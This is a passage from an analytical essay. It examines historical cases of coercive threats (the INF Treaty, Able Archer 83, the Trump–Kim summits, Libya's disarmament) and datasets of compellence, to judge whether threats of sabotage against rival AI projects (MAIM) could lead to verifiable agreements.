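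Brooks and Wohlforth tested their argument on the regime's conservatives. If new ideas had driven the retreat, officials who rejected those ideas should have seen the same economic figures and insisted on carrying on. Instead most went along with the retreat, and their opposition was late and disorganized. This is good evidence that the economy made some kind of retreat likely. It is weaker evidence about the INF Treaty, because several people who accepted the general course fought against particular concessions. Economic decline also can't explain why the Soviets split up the package in February 1987, since Yakovlev's reasons for doing so concerned American politics.

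### The case for Gorbachev and his advisers

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista credits scientists and doctors who worked together across the Iron Curtain, in groups such as the Pugwash movement, and carried ideas about disarmament to Soviet leaders. The physicists who talked Gorbachev out of his fear of SDI fit this account well, as does the diary of his aide Anatoly Chernyaev. In January 1986 Chernyaev wrote that Gorbachev was determined to end the arms race because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally," a belief that would have given Gorbachev much less to fear from signing an agreement.

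The dispute over the Oka missile shows how much depended on Gorbachev. The Soviet military was proud of the Oka and had tested it to a range of only 400 kilometers, below the treaty's limit. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Akhromeyev out of the room while they conceded it to Shultz. The defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime." In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and other senior officers. A general secretary who deferred to his marshals would probably have kept the Oka and might have lost the treaty. The concession was less generous than the military claimed, though. An internal paper from October 1987 put the missile's real range at up to 600 kilometers and advised against telling the Americans.

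The origin of the abolition plan is a reason not to give ideas most of the credit. Conservative officers wrote it, partly for propaganda and partly to preserve the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, and some of Gorbachev's reformers distrusted it. Gorbachev adopted it anyway, and according to his spokesman this trapped the military into supporting deep cuts.

An old-school Soviet leader who made the same concessions under the same pressures would be the best evidence against the importance of ideas. Andropov and Chernenko faced NATO's missiles and a failing economy and made no such deal, but both were dying and had little time to try. Suri concludes in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* that any persuasive account needs both the leaders and the economic and social changes around them, which seems right for the treaty too. Decline gave Moscow a reason to settle, it stood to gain the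 removal of the Pershings, and Gorbachev was willing to overrule the people who objected.

### The Able Archer scare

Critics of pressure argue that it brought the superpowers close to war before it led to an agreement. From November 7 to 11, 1983, just before the first Pershing IIs arrived, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. In 1990 a White House advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger." The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to get the board's report released, says it shows that the scare was real.

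For *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles searched archives across the former Soviet bloc and found no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack during NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise. The Politburo met four days after the exercise and discussed domestic business. Soviet forces ended a partial alert on November 9, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear strikes, which would have been the worst time to do so if they feared an attack. An East German spy inside NATO headquarters had reported no preparations for war.

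American intelligence records that the National Security Archive published in 2021 complicate this picture. They describe a Soviet air army whose alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. But local commanders could have taken such steps even if the Politburo, which decided whether to negotiate, was not afraid. Miles has stronger evidence on whether the Politburo was afraid, though Russia still keeps the KGB's files closed.

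The scare is therefore poor evidence that fear delayed a treaty. The Soviets walked out of the talks later that month in response to the missiles themselves. To prove a delay, we would need to find a Soviet plan for a deal that leaders abandoned because they felt threatened. The closest example is the offer of 162 missiles. Moscow withdrew from the talks after NATO deployed, but it had made that offer under the same threat. The deaths of three Soviet leaders between November 1982 and March 1985 also help explain why so little happened.

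Soviet fear may even have helped by changing minds in Washington. Reagan heard reports of Soviet alarm and wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat," according to a document in another National Security Archive collection. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, agrees with Miles that the war scare was largely a myth, but notes that Reagan's belief in it helped persuade him to seek steadier relations. Imagining the other side's view often made survey respondents more hawkish, but it seems to have had the opposite effect on Reagan.

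### How sabotage differs from a missile deployment

The history of the INF Treaty supports a limited version of the case for threats. A threat can contribute to an agreement if it comes with an explicit offer and the threatening state is willing to give up the means of carrying it out. In this case, agreement also required a new Soviet leader.

NATO could easily meet the second condition because both sides could count missiles and inspectors could watch crews destroy them. The means of sabotage are mostly hidden access to a rival's networks and knowledge of its weak points. A state cannot show that it has given these up. If it disclosed them, the rival would fix the weaknesses and wonder what else it had missed. The treaty also removed the Pershings for good, which was much of its appeal to Soviet officers, but under MAIM a state that signed an agreement would still face the threat of sabotage.

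NATO could also carry out its threat without hurting anyone. The Pershings frightened Moscow for four years, but they destroyed nothing, and NATO could withdraw them. A state that carries out a sabotage threat has attacked its rival and cannot undo the attack. The closest equivalent to NATO's deployment would be to display the ability to sabotage a project and then wait.

Eight years passed between NATO's decision and the treaty, and for more than five of them the Soviet Union had leaders who would not accept the terms. If automated AI research moves as fast as MAIM's supporters fear, a state threatening sabotage may not be able to wait for new leaders and would have to reach an agreement with whoever was in power.

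## Did "fire and fury" bring North Korea to the Singapore summit?

A new Soviet leader helps explain the INF Treaty, but Kim Jong Un led North Korea through both the nuclear crisis of 2017 and the diplomacy that followed. In August 2017 Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury like the world has never seen." Ten months later he and Kim signed a joint statement in Singapore. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Trump credited his "maximum pressure" campaign, along with help from China, for Kim's interest in talks. If he was right, the case is encouraging for people who expect sabotage threats to produce agreements on AI.

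### From missile tests to an invitation

On January 1, 2017, almost three weeks before Trump took office, Kim announced that North Korea was in the final stage of preparing to test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States. Trump tweeted, "It won't happen!" By the end of March his administration had settled on a policy of maximum pressure. This meant tightening sanctions until North Korea gave up its nuclear weapons, and considering a preventive attack if nothing else worked (Aoki 2019, *North Korea’s Shift to Diplomacy in 2018*).

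The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea* gives a chronology of what happened next. North Korea tested its first ICBM on July 4 and another on July 28. On August 5 the UN Security Council banned its exports of coal, iron and seafood. Three days later Trump warned that further North Korean threats would be met with "fire and fury," and North Korea's military replied that it was studying a plan to fire missiles into the waters around Guam, an American island with a major air base. On September 3 North Korea carried out its sixth and most powerful nuclear test, which brought more sanctions.

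On September 19 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "totally destroy" North Korea if it had to defend itself or its allies. Kim replied in a statement under his own name, which Aoki calls unprecedented. He wrote that the speech had "convinced me, rather than frightening or stopping me," that he had chosen the right path.

On November 28 North Korea launched the Hwasong-15, its largest missile yet, and Kim declared that his country had completed its "state nuclear force." In December a British newspaper reported that Washington was planning a "bloody nose" attack, a limited strike to show it was serious. The White House reportedly dropped its candidate for ambassador to South Korea, Victor Cha, after he argued against a preventive strike. A State Department official told senators in February that no bloody-nose strategy existed. Meanwhile the Security Council had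 tightened sanctions again on December 22, cutting fuel imports and ordering North Koreans working abroad to go home.

In his 2018 New Year's Day speech, Kim boasted that the whole American mainland was within range and told his factories to mass-produce warheads. But he also offered to send a delegation to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Trump and the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, postponed their joint military exercises until after the games, and Kim's sister attended the opening ceremony.

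On March 5 Kim told visiting South Korean envoys that he was willing to discuss denuclearization with the United States and would not test nuclear weapons or missiles while talks continued. The envoys went to Washington with an invitation for Trump to meet Kim, which Trump accepted on March 8. In April Kim announced that he no longer needed to test nuclear weapons or longer-range missiles, and that North Korea would concentrate on its economy.

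### The "Libya model"

A comparison with Libya, which gave up a nuclear weapons program in 2003, nearly prevented the summit. On April 29 Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, said the administration was looking at the "Libya model." He meant that Kim should surrender his whole program quickly, before receiving anything in return. But in 2011 Libyan rebels, backed by the United States and other NATO members, had overthrown and killed the country's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi.

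*‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* (Davenport and Atlas, 2018) describes how the quarrel escalated. On May 16 Kim Kye Gwan, a senior North Korean diplomat, accused Washington of wanting to impose on his country "the destiny of Libya or Iraq." Trump tried to calm things the next day but apparently confused Libya's disarmament deal with the war there. He said that Kim Jong Un would stay in power if he made an agreement, and that North Korea would suffer Libya's fate if he did not. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning on Fox News on May 21. When the interviewer suggested that some people saw this as a threat, Pence called it "more of a fact" and said military options "never came off" the table (Defense One, 2018).

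The warning was a problem because Qaddafi had made a deal. A North Korean official could easily conclude that Qaddafi died because he had disarmed, which made complying look at least as dangerous as refusing. Trump had also pulled out of the Iran nuclear deal less than two weeks before Pence spoke, giving Pyongyang more reason to doubt American promises. Careless talk was enough to cause the kind of assurance failure Pauly describes.

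On May 24 another North Korean diplomat, Choe Son Hui, said Washington could choose between a meeting room and a "nuclear-to-nuclear showdown." Trump canceled the summit the same day, hours after North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site. Pyongyang responded mildly, saying it would talk at any time, and within a day Trump said the two sides were in contact again. Kim and Moon held a hastily arranged meeting on May 26, and on June 1 Trump confirmed the summit would go ahead.

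So the talks recovered within days. It is harder to judge whether the remarks did lasting damage to the prospects for disarmament. They gave Kim another argument for keeping his weapons until the United States made concessions, but he probably already thought he should. On May 7, two weeks before Pence's interview, Kim had reportedly told Xi Jinping that he wanted to disarm in stages, with matching steps by the other side.

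### Talks, a text and verified limits

A threat can lead to talks, a signed text or limits that the other side can verify. The Singapore summit produced talks and a signed text. In the statement of June 12, 2018, Trump and Kim agreed to establish new relations, build a lasting peace, "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" and recover the remains of American soldiers. The statement had no timetable or provision for verification and did not mention missiles. The two governments also disagreed about what denuclearization meant. Washington wanted North Korea to eliminate its program, while Pyongyang also wanted to discuss the American nuclear weapons that protect South Korea and Japan.

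Trump also suspended the large joint exercises with South Korea. After more than a year of threats and sanctions, this and Kim's pause in testing came close to the "freeze-for-freeze" that China had proposed in March 2017. The United States had rejected that proposal, as recently as January 2018, and there is no sign that Kim would have accepted it when China first made it.

The pause mattered even though nobody had negotiated it. *DPRK History*, a review by Stanford University's CISAC, judged that ending the tests had reduced the danger and stopped further progress. Other countries could tell that North Korea was keeping its word because long-range launches and nuclear explosions are hard to hide. But Kim had announced the pause himself and could end it whenever he liked. Although he had invited journalists to watch the demolition at the test site, no inspectors from the test ban organization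 examined the result.

Inspecting the rest of the program would have required much more trust. American officials first wanted a full written list of North Korea's weapons, production sites and missiles. According to Kile's *North Korean–United States nuclear diplomacy*, Kim repeatedly refused to provide one without a peace treaty, because it would show an enemy what to target. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this kind of objection, and a government whose data centers were under threat could raise it too.

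Kim and Trump came closest to an inspected limit in Hanoi on February 27 and 28, 2019. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said afterward that his side had offered to dismantle all the plutonium and uranium facilities at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, with American experts taking part. In return it wanted the Security Council to lift five sanctions resolutions from 2016 and 2017. Ri called this partial relief, while Trump said Kim had asked for an end to all sanctions. The two accounts may describe the same demand, since the five resolutions covered the mineral exports and fuel imports that mattered most to the economy.

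Trump refused because North Korea would have kept its warheads and missiles, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo added that it probably had undisclosed fuel plants elsewhere. Trump and Kim met briefly at the Korean border that June and agreed to resume negotiations, but talks in Stockholm in October broke down after two days.

### Five explanations for Kim's turn

The explanations below lead to different predictions about when Kim would change course and what he would offer. Aoki's paper tests the first four against official statements and the dates of events.

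| Explanation | When Kim should have moved | What he should have offered | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military threats | Soon after the warnings of August and September 2017 | Limits on the weapons that prompted the warnings | Poorly, though threats may have cut testing short |
| Sanctions | Once shortages became serious | Nuclear facilities in return for trade | Uncertain on timing, well on the Hanoi offer |
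| Completed deterrent | After a successful ICBM test | A halt to tests, with the arsenal intact | Well on both |
| South Korean diplomacy | Soon after Moon's overtures of mid-2017 | Better relations with Seoul first | Poorly on timing, well on the route |
| Trump's willingness to meet | After a believable signal from Trump | A meeting of leaders with few details settled | Cannot explain January 2018, but explains the pace afterward |

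Trump's threats did not stop the weapons program. After the "fire and fury" warning, North Korea tested its most powerful bomb and its largest missile. In April 2017 NBC News had reported that Washington was considering a strike if North Korea held a sixth nuclear test. North Korea held the test and no strike came, which must have made later warnings less frightening. The Congressional Research Service chronology shows no launches between mid-September and late November, which a supporter of threats might read as hesitation, but North Korea then tested the Hwasong-15.

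The threats may have worked better as deterrence than as compellence. North Korea never fired missiles toward Guam, and on August 16 Trump praised Kim for a "very wise" decision. It also never exploded a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific, which its foreign minister had suggested in September. North Korea may never have intended to do either, but Kim could forgo both without giving up anything he had built.

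A better argument that pressure worked is that Kim stopped testing too soon. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought North Korea needed at least two more years and several more tests before it could reliably hit the United States. Aoki suggests that Kim may have declared success early because further tests had become too risky. But Kim may also have stopped because he was content to look capable of an attack.

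Aoki thinks pressure may also have sped up the program, since North Korea tested three ICBMs in five months. Kim had announced his plan before Trump became president, so the threats did not create it. If they did speed up the program, they may have led to an earlier summit only because North Korea got the missile sooner.

There is more evidence that *sanctions* brought North Korea to the summit. Pompeo, then CIA director, said in March 2018 that pressure had "caused North Korea to reach out," and the UN secretary-general partly agreed. 38 North's *Obituary* (2018), an assessment by a website specializing in North Korea, describes Kim as starting the year isolated and under severe economic and military pressure. North Korean officials also complained openly about the harm to ordinary people, which was unusual for a government that boasts of its self-reliance.

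The dates fit this explanation less well. The December sanctions were only ten days old when Kim gave his New Year's speech, so he could have feared their effects but not yet felt them. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, acknowledged that Trump had not fully implemented maximum pressure when Kim turned to diplomacy. It added that progress on weapons may have given Kim the confidence to negotiate (FDD 2019). In July 2017, Russia's refusal to call North Korea's new missile an ICBM made it harder for the United States to win tougher sanctions, yet North Korea criticized Russia for doubting its achievement. It evidently cared more about its reputation as a nuclear power than about its trade.

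At Hanoi, however, Kim made his most substantial offer in exchange for sanctions relief. Sanctions may therefore explain what he wanted from diplomacy better than they explain when he began it.

The *completed deterrent* explanation fits the timing best. Kim said at the start of 2017 that he was close to his goal, rejected or ignored other governments' overtures until he had declared it achieved, and changed course about five weeks later. His early offers also fit, because he gave up tests that he said he no longer needed while ordering more warheads. Aoki concludes that this explanation is the strongest, and I see no other that fits the dates better.

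This evidence comes mostly from North Korean statements, though, and Kim could choose when to declare success. Having a deterrent also explains why he felt safe enough to negotiate, but not what he hoped to gain.

Moon's diplomacy came too early to explain when Kim changed course. Moon invited North Korea to the Olympics in June 2017 and heard nothing encouraging for six months. Aoki thinks Kim could have changed course without Moon. But Moon gave Kim an easy first step that did not look like yielding to Trump, and Moon's envoys delivered the invitation that led to the Singapore summit.

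Trump's willingness to meet Kim came too late to explain Kim's overture. Trump had talked during his 2016 campaign about sharing a hamburger with Kim, but in October 2017 he said that his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, was wasting his time trying to negotiate. When Tillerson offered talks without preconditions on December 13, the White House distanced itself from him. Kim then approached Seoul before Washington. But Trump's eagerness after he accepted the invitation probably explains why the leaders met within about three months, before their officials had settled much.

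These explanations are compatible. A leader who had finished his most important tests and wanted sanctions lifted had reason to negotiate in 2018 even without the threat of "fire and fury". Fear of an attack may also have contributed, but the evidence that the threats led to the summit is weaker than the order of events suggests.

### After the summits

North Korea resumed short-range ballistic missile tests in May 2019. That December, Kim said he no longer felt bound by his pause on nuclear and long-range tests, though he did not formally end it. North Korea launched an intermediate-range missile in January 2022 and an ICBM two months later. The pause on ICBM launches had lasted more than four years, much longer than the negotiations.

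In September 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible and setting out when it might use nuclear weapons first. It added its nuclear policy to the constitution a year later. In 2018 Davenport and Atlas put its arsenal at 10 to 20 warheads. In *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man*, Croucher (2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate of about 60 warheads, with enough material for at least 30 more.

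Trump offered to meet Kim again during a trip to Asia in November 2026, and Kim ignored him. Days later Kim visited plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons to cope with threats from the United States and South Korea, according to the Associated Press's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

Kim had both an effective deterrent and a willing American president in 2026, so the rebuff shows that these are not enough to bring him to a summit. One difference from 2018 is that North Korea signed a defense treaty with Russia in 2024 and has sent it troops and ammunition, so sanctions relief is probably worth less to Kim now. That would fit the idea that sanctions gave him a reason to bargain in 2018, but his experience at Hanoi may also have discouraged him.

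### What carries over to AI

If a government threatened an AI project and then got a summit, Singapore would be a reason to wait and see whether inspectors arrived before declaring success. Singapore also shows how a careless example can undermine an assurance. American officials who wanted China to limit its AI would have to explain why China would be safer after complying than Qaddafi was after giving up his weapons programs.

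MAIM's supporters could fairly argue that the threats of 2017 were badly made. At various times Washington objected to North Korean threats, to missile and nuclear tests, and to the existence of the weapons. Its officials also disagreed in public about whether to talk, so Kim could not easily have known what would keep him safe. A private warning about one clearly defined activity might have worked better.

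The imbalance of power also makes the comparison unreliable. The United States could cut off trade with North Korea at almost no cost, but doing the same to China would hurt Americans badly, and China could retaliate. On the other hand, Kim saw nuclear weapons as his only real protection against a much stronger enemy. China already has a nuclear arsenal, so it might have less to fear from limits on AI, unless its leaders thought American AI could make that arsenal useless.

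North Korea had also been testing nuclear bombs since 2006, and by the time Trump took office it had enough material for an estimated 13 to 21 of them. Washington was demanding that Kim give up something he already had. A warning against building superintelligence should be easier to obey because superintelligence does not yet exist, though a demand to dismantle existing data centers would be closer to the Korean case.

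Finally, Kim's bomb protected him but didn't let him dominate anyone, so he still had reasons to bargain after he finished it. A state that built superintelligence first might be able to dominate the others and have no reason to bargain. If threats made it hurry, as they may have made Kim hurry, it could finish before negotiations started.

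## How often do threats end in agreement across many cases?

NATO's threat to deploy missiles led to an inspected treaty, while Trump's threats against North Korea preceded a summit that produced no inspections. Two cases can't show which outcome is more common, so political scientists have collected dozens or hundreds of threats and counted how many worked. By most counts, demands backed by force fail more often than they succeed. But scholars disagree about how to classify cases, and their totals leave out many of the threats that matter most for MAIM.

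### A century of ultimatums

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. The target fully complied in 87 of them, or 41 percent.

Sechser counted only demands to change an existing situation. He left out China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed. The same rule would exclude a warning against starting fully automated AI research. He also excluded threats that came without a stated demand. A demand to admit inspectors would count if military force backed it.

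For comparison, Sechser cites two studies in which threats meant to protect an ally from attack succeeded 59 and 50 percent of the time. This fits the common view that deterrence is easier than compellence, but he calls the comparison tentative. A state that never attacks may never have intended to, so a deterrent threat can be counted as a success when it had no effect.

Military strength did not seem to help. States that outspent their targets on defense won full compliance 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for states that spent less. Nuclear powers threatening countries without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases. Sechser suggests that a strong challenger gives its target more reason to stand firm to protect its reputation. Pauly would point to the assurance dilemma, since a powerful state has more trouble making a believable promise to stop. However, *The Cost-Capitulation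 Paradox*, a Stanford thesis that draws on more than 124,000 archival documents about American threats since 1970, questions existing theories of assurance and of how states make threats believable. The pattern may also arise because weak states threaten only when they have an unusually good chance of success.

Shows of force made more difference. Threats accompanied by military maneuvers or mobilization succeeded half the time, while other threats succeeded only one time in eight. A state threatening sabotage could not easily make a similar show of force without revealing its access to the rival's networks.

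The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* finds that vague American demands are less likely to succeed, perhaps because the target misunderstands them and defies them by accident. This counts against Hendrycks and Khoja's view that red lines for AI can safely start out vague.

### One case, several verdicts

*The United States and Coercive Diplomacy*, a 2003 book edited by Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, examines American attempts to change others' behavior through threats or limited force. Its seven case studies cover Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo, Haiti, North Korea, the Taiwan Strait, Iraq and terrorism. At a US Institute of Peace briefing that year, Art said the United States had achieved its aims in 20 percent of the cases.

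Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the Clinton administration, told the same audience that the book was wrong to count the 1994 nuclear agreement as a failure. He thought threats of force had won some concessions, but admitted that their effects couldn't be separated from those of inducements. North Korea later cheated, but Gallucci said many American officials had expected that and had mainly wanted to stop the program they knew about. William Drennan, who wrote the book's chapter on the case, argued that North Korea had coerced the United States.

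This disagreement matters for MAIM because the 1994 agreement is one of the few outcomes in the book that resembles an inspected limit on a dangerous technology. It also affects the success rate, because reclassifying one of eight cases from failure to success raises the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Scholars also disagree about when a threat ends and a war begins. In *When Is Coercion Successful?*, Bratton (2005) describes how one scholar called the 1991 Gulf War a failure of coercion because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait until it was attacked. Another called it a success because bombing got Iraqi forces out without anyone having to conquer Iraq. The same problem would arise if a state ignored a sabotage threat, lost a data center and then signed an agreement. The attack might have helped produce the agreement, but the threat would have failed.

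Success rates include some threats that were never meant to work. In a review of Art and Cronin's book, Norton (2004) notes that leaders may issue an ultimatum to convince their own public that they have tried everything before going to war. These cases lower the rate but don't show much about how often sincere threats succeed.

Counting rules can also inflate the number of successes. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann later studied whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their book, points out that three of the ten successes by nuclear powers were the same event. The United States, France and Britain had together made Serbia pull its heavy artillery back from Sarajevo, and this was counted as a separate success for each country.

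The table compares several published rates. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* reports the figure that combines Art and Cronin's cases with earlier ones studied by Alexander George. Downes and Glaser's *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024) looks at nuclear compellence, and Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) collects other scholars' estimates for American threats.

| Source | Cases counted | Success rate |
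|---|---|---|
| Sechser | 210 military demands | 41 percent |
| Sechser | The 163 in which the challenger spent more on defense | 36 percent |
| Art and Cronin, with George | American coercive diplomacy | 32 percent |
| Art | American coercive diplomacy since the Cold War | 20 percent |
| Downes and Glaser | Nuclear compellence | 30 percent |
| Estimates cited by Pauly | American threats | 18, 29 or 31 percent |

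These studies use different definitions and some of their cases overlap, so their agreement that threats usually fail is less impressive than it looks.

### Libya's disarmament

On December 19, 2003, Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programs and admit inspectors. Jentleson and Whytock call this the strongest success for coercive diplomacy since the Cuban missile crisis. But officials and scholars disagreed about whether force, sanctions or patient bargaining led to the agreement.

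The argument that force persuaded Libya relies mostly on timing. American troops captured Saddam Hussein six days before Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and George W. Bush said that Libya had understood he would enforce his doctrine of preemption. British officials thought the Libyans had become serious about a deal in March 2003, the month the United States invaded Iraq.

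Supporters of sanctions can point to Libya's oil industry, which depended on American technology. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had been searching junkyards for old parts to recondition. The United Nations suspended its sanctions that year, but the United States kept its own. Libya had to get the American sanctions lifted before it could modernize its oil fields.

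The case for bargaining begins with secret talks in May 1999. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says Libya offered to end its weapons programs in the first round, almost four years before the invasion of Iraq. The United States chose to deal first with the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Over the next few years, American and British negotiators repeatedly assured the Libyans that they wanted to change Libya's policies, not its government.

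Indyk's account weakens the argument for force, but it does not prove that Libya was ready to disarm in 1999. In 2000 Libya acquired two advanced centrifuges and ordered 10,000 more, and it later obtained a design for a bomb. Either the offer was insincere or Qaddafi wanted more to bargain with. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge equipment to Libya, which made it pointless for Libya to keep denying its nuclear program.

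Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force contributed but was probably not the most important factor. They base this partly on a comparison with the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan bombed Libya and imposed American sanctions without success. His administration wanted to remove Qaddafi, who therefore had little to gain by complying. Because Qaddafi ruled throughout, the comparison rules out a change of leader as the explanation. But Washington's better strategy was not the only change. By the late 1990s, Libya's economy had deteriorated and Qaddafi faced a growing Islamist revolt.

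A dataset that records Libya only as a success leaves out all of this, as well as Qaddafi's overthrow in 2011, which NATO supported. Pauly argues in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* that the United States and Britain broke the assurance they had given Qaddafi in 2003. Common Dreams (2013) reported that hardliners in Iran were citing his fate as a reason to concede nothing on their nuclear program.

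Iran accepted nuclear limits two years after Qaddafi's death, so his death did not make such agreements impossible. But a CNAS (2019) commentary warned that Washington kept punishing adversaries that had limited their nuclear programs, and that this would make sanctions less useful against proliferation. Libya's 2003 deal may therefore count as a success for one threat, even though its aftermath may have made later threats less effective.

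### What rivals learn from each other

Two states that confront each other repeatedly also remember how the last crisis ended. Russell Leng, a political scientist at Middlebury College, studied this problem for about two decades. Wheeler and Leng (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, sorted the strategies that states used in 20 serious disputes into four types:

- Bullying: making harsher threats until the other side gives in.
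- Reciprocating: answering firmness with firmness and cooperation with cooperation.
- Appeasing: making concessions to end the dispute.
- Trial and error: keeping whatever works and changing whatever does not.

Their results favored reciprocating as a way to avoid both war and diplomatic defeat. *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (Leng 1993) found that this strategy worked better when a state showed resolve before offering to cooperate, combined rewards with punishments, and stated its intentions openly. That is encouraging for people who want to pair sabotage threats with an offer, and less so for anyone who hopes a friendly gesture alone will start negotiations. But a state can show resolve without threatening sabotage, for example by making its own AI industry harder to attack.

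Leng's work on repeated crises is less encouraging. Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, expected leaders to treat the outcome of one crisis as a lesson about power and resolve, so a government that had backed down would probably decide it had been too soft. Leng (2000), in *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises*, compared three pairs of postwar rivals (the two superpowers, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan). These rivals went through twelve major crises and seven wars in about 25 years, and the lessons their leaders drew usually made their bargaining more dangerous.

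This is the kind of damage critics of MAIM fear, and success rates may not reflect it. If China gave in to an American sabotage threat and then resolved never to do so again, the threat would count as a success in a dataset, but the damage would come later, when the two countries needed a broader agreement.

### Nuclear programs that never began

Economic threats can also work before any sanctions are imposed. Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* counts threats to disrupt trade as coercion, as well as the disruption itself. A study that covers only imposed sanctions will miss cases where the target gives in at once.

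Nicholas Miller applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). A Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980 but only a couple have done so since. Miller argues that the decline came about because Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat of sanctions credible, which deterred governments with a lot to lose from starting programs. The sanctions failed to halt programs already under way, probably because the governments that went ahead were those that cared least about being punished.

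Other changes, including growing membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, may explain part of the decline. But Miller's argument explains both why sanctions failed against existing programs and why there were few new ones. It is the best statistical support for the idea that threats can produce restraint.

The evidence supports threats made early, but the United States and China already have large AI industries. American nonproliferation policy also applied to friendly countries. The case studies in Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* include France and Taiwan as well as Iran. A general rule may cause less resentment than a threat aimed at one rival. Many of the governments restrained by American policy also depended on American trade or protection far more than China does.

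Sanctions and sabotage also require different assurances. Pauly points out that sanctions are usually in force during negotiations, so the coercer has to promise to lift them, whereas a state threatening military force only has to promise not to act. Lifting sanctions is often difficult, and between 2009 and 2019 the US Treasury added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its sanctions lists as it removed. A sabotage threat should be easier to withdraw in this respect, though the rival would struggle to confirm that the threat had ended.

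### How selection distorts the record

Suppose 100 governments know that starting a certain project will bring a threat of attack. Sixty are deterred and never start. The other 40 go ahead and receive the threat, and 10 of them then stop. A dataset of explicit threats would leave out the first 60 and show a success rate of 25 percent (10 of 40), although 70 of the 100 governments ended up without the project.

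That 70 percent is too high if many of the governments never wanted the project. If 50 of the 60 that held back didn't want it anyway, the threat stopped 20 of the 50 that did, or 40 percent. The figure also misses governments that hide their projects because they expect an attack, since they may look exactly like governments that have given up.

A different distortion arises when governments turn to threats only after talks have failed. Suppose there are 100 disputes over a dangerous technology, half between friendly states and half between hostile ones. The friendly states never threaten each other and reach agreement 80 percent of the time. In every hostile dispute one side makes a threat, and 20 percent of these disputes end in agreement. A careless observer might conclude that threats reduce the chance of agreement by 60 percentage points.

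To find the real effect of the threats, the observer would have to know what the hostile states would have done without them. The table shows two possibilities.

| Real effect of threats | Hostile states without threats (nobody observes this) | Hostile states with threats | Friendly states without threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats double the chance of agreement | 10 percent | 20 percent | 80 percent |
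| Threats cut the chance by a third | 30 percent | 20 percent | 80 percent |

The two observable figures are the same in both rows, so a low success rate is compatible with threats that help negotiations and with threats that poison them.

Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. A state that threatens a rival already about to concede may get credit for the concession. Sechser doubts that this happens often, because a challenger would have little reason to demand something it was about to receive. But Libya's offer in 1999 suggests that a target may be willing to bargain before the coercer notices or is ready to accept.

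### Compliance and arms control

Most of these studies measure whether a state did what the threat demanded. MAIM's supporters also need to know whether the two states could later negotiate limits that both would keep, and the studies rarely cover that.

Sechser's data contain few disputes between equals. Only 20 of the 242 pairs of challengers and targets involved one major power threatening another. If 8 of those 20 threats had succeeded, for example, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent from chance alone. The pairs are also not all independent, because a single crisis can produce several. Major powers may usually avoid threatening each other because they expect defiance or war, which would make the few threats they do issue unrepresentative.

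Two of the 20 cases, the 1962 missile crisis and a 1970 dispute over a submarine base at Cienfuegos, are fairly close to the AI case because the United States was trying to stop the Soviet Union from completing military projects in Cuba. The superpowers signed the partial nuclear test ban within a year of the first and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty within two years of the second, so threats between equals evidently do not rule out arms control. But negotiations on both subjects had begun before the crises, and the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its missile force between the two crises. The dataset stops when the Soviets comply, so it includes neither the treaties nor the buildup.

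Nuclear nonproliferation cases are closer in subject to AI. Pauly counts at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to enforce nonproliferation. He examined four in detail, involving South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In all four, the states making the threats were much stronger than the target.

Sabotage threats are even scarcer. States usually prepare sabotage in secret and may never state a demand, so Sechser's rules would exclude many of the threats that MAIM's supporters expect. The record of attacks on nuclear sites includes some sabotage, but not cases in which a government discovered the preparations and negotiated before anything happened.

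## What do US–China dealings over AI show so far?

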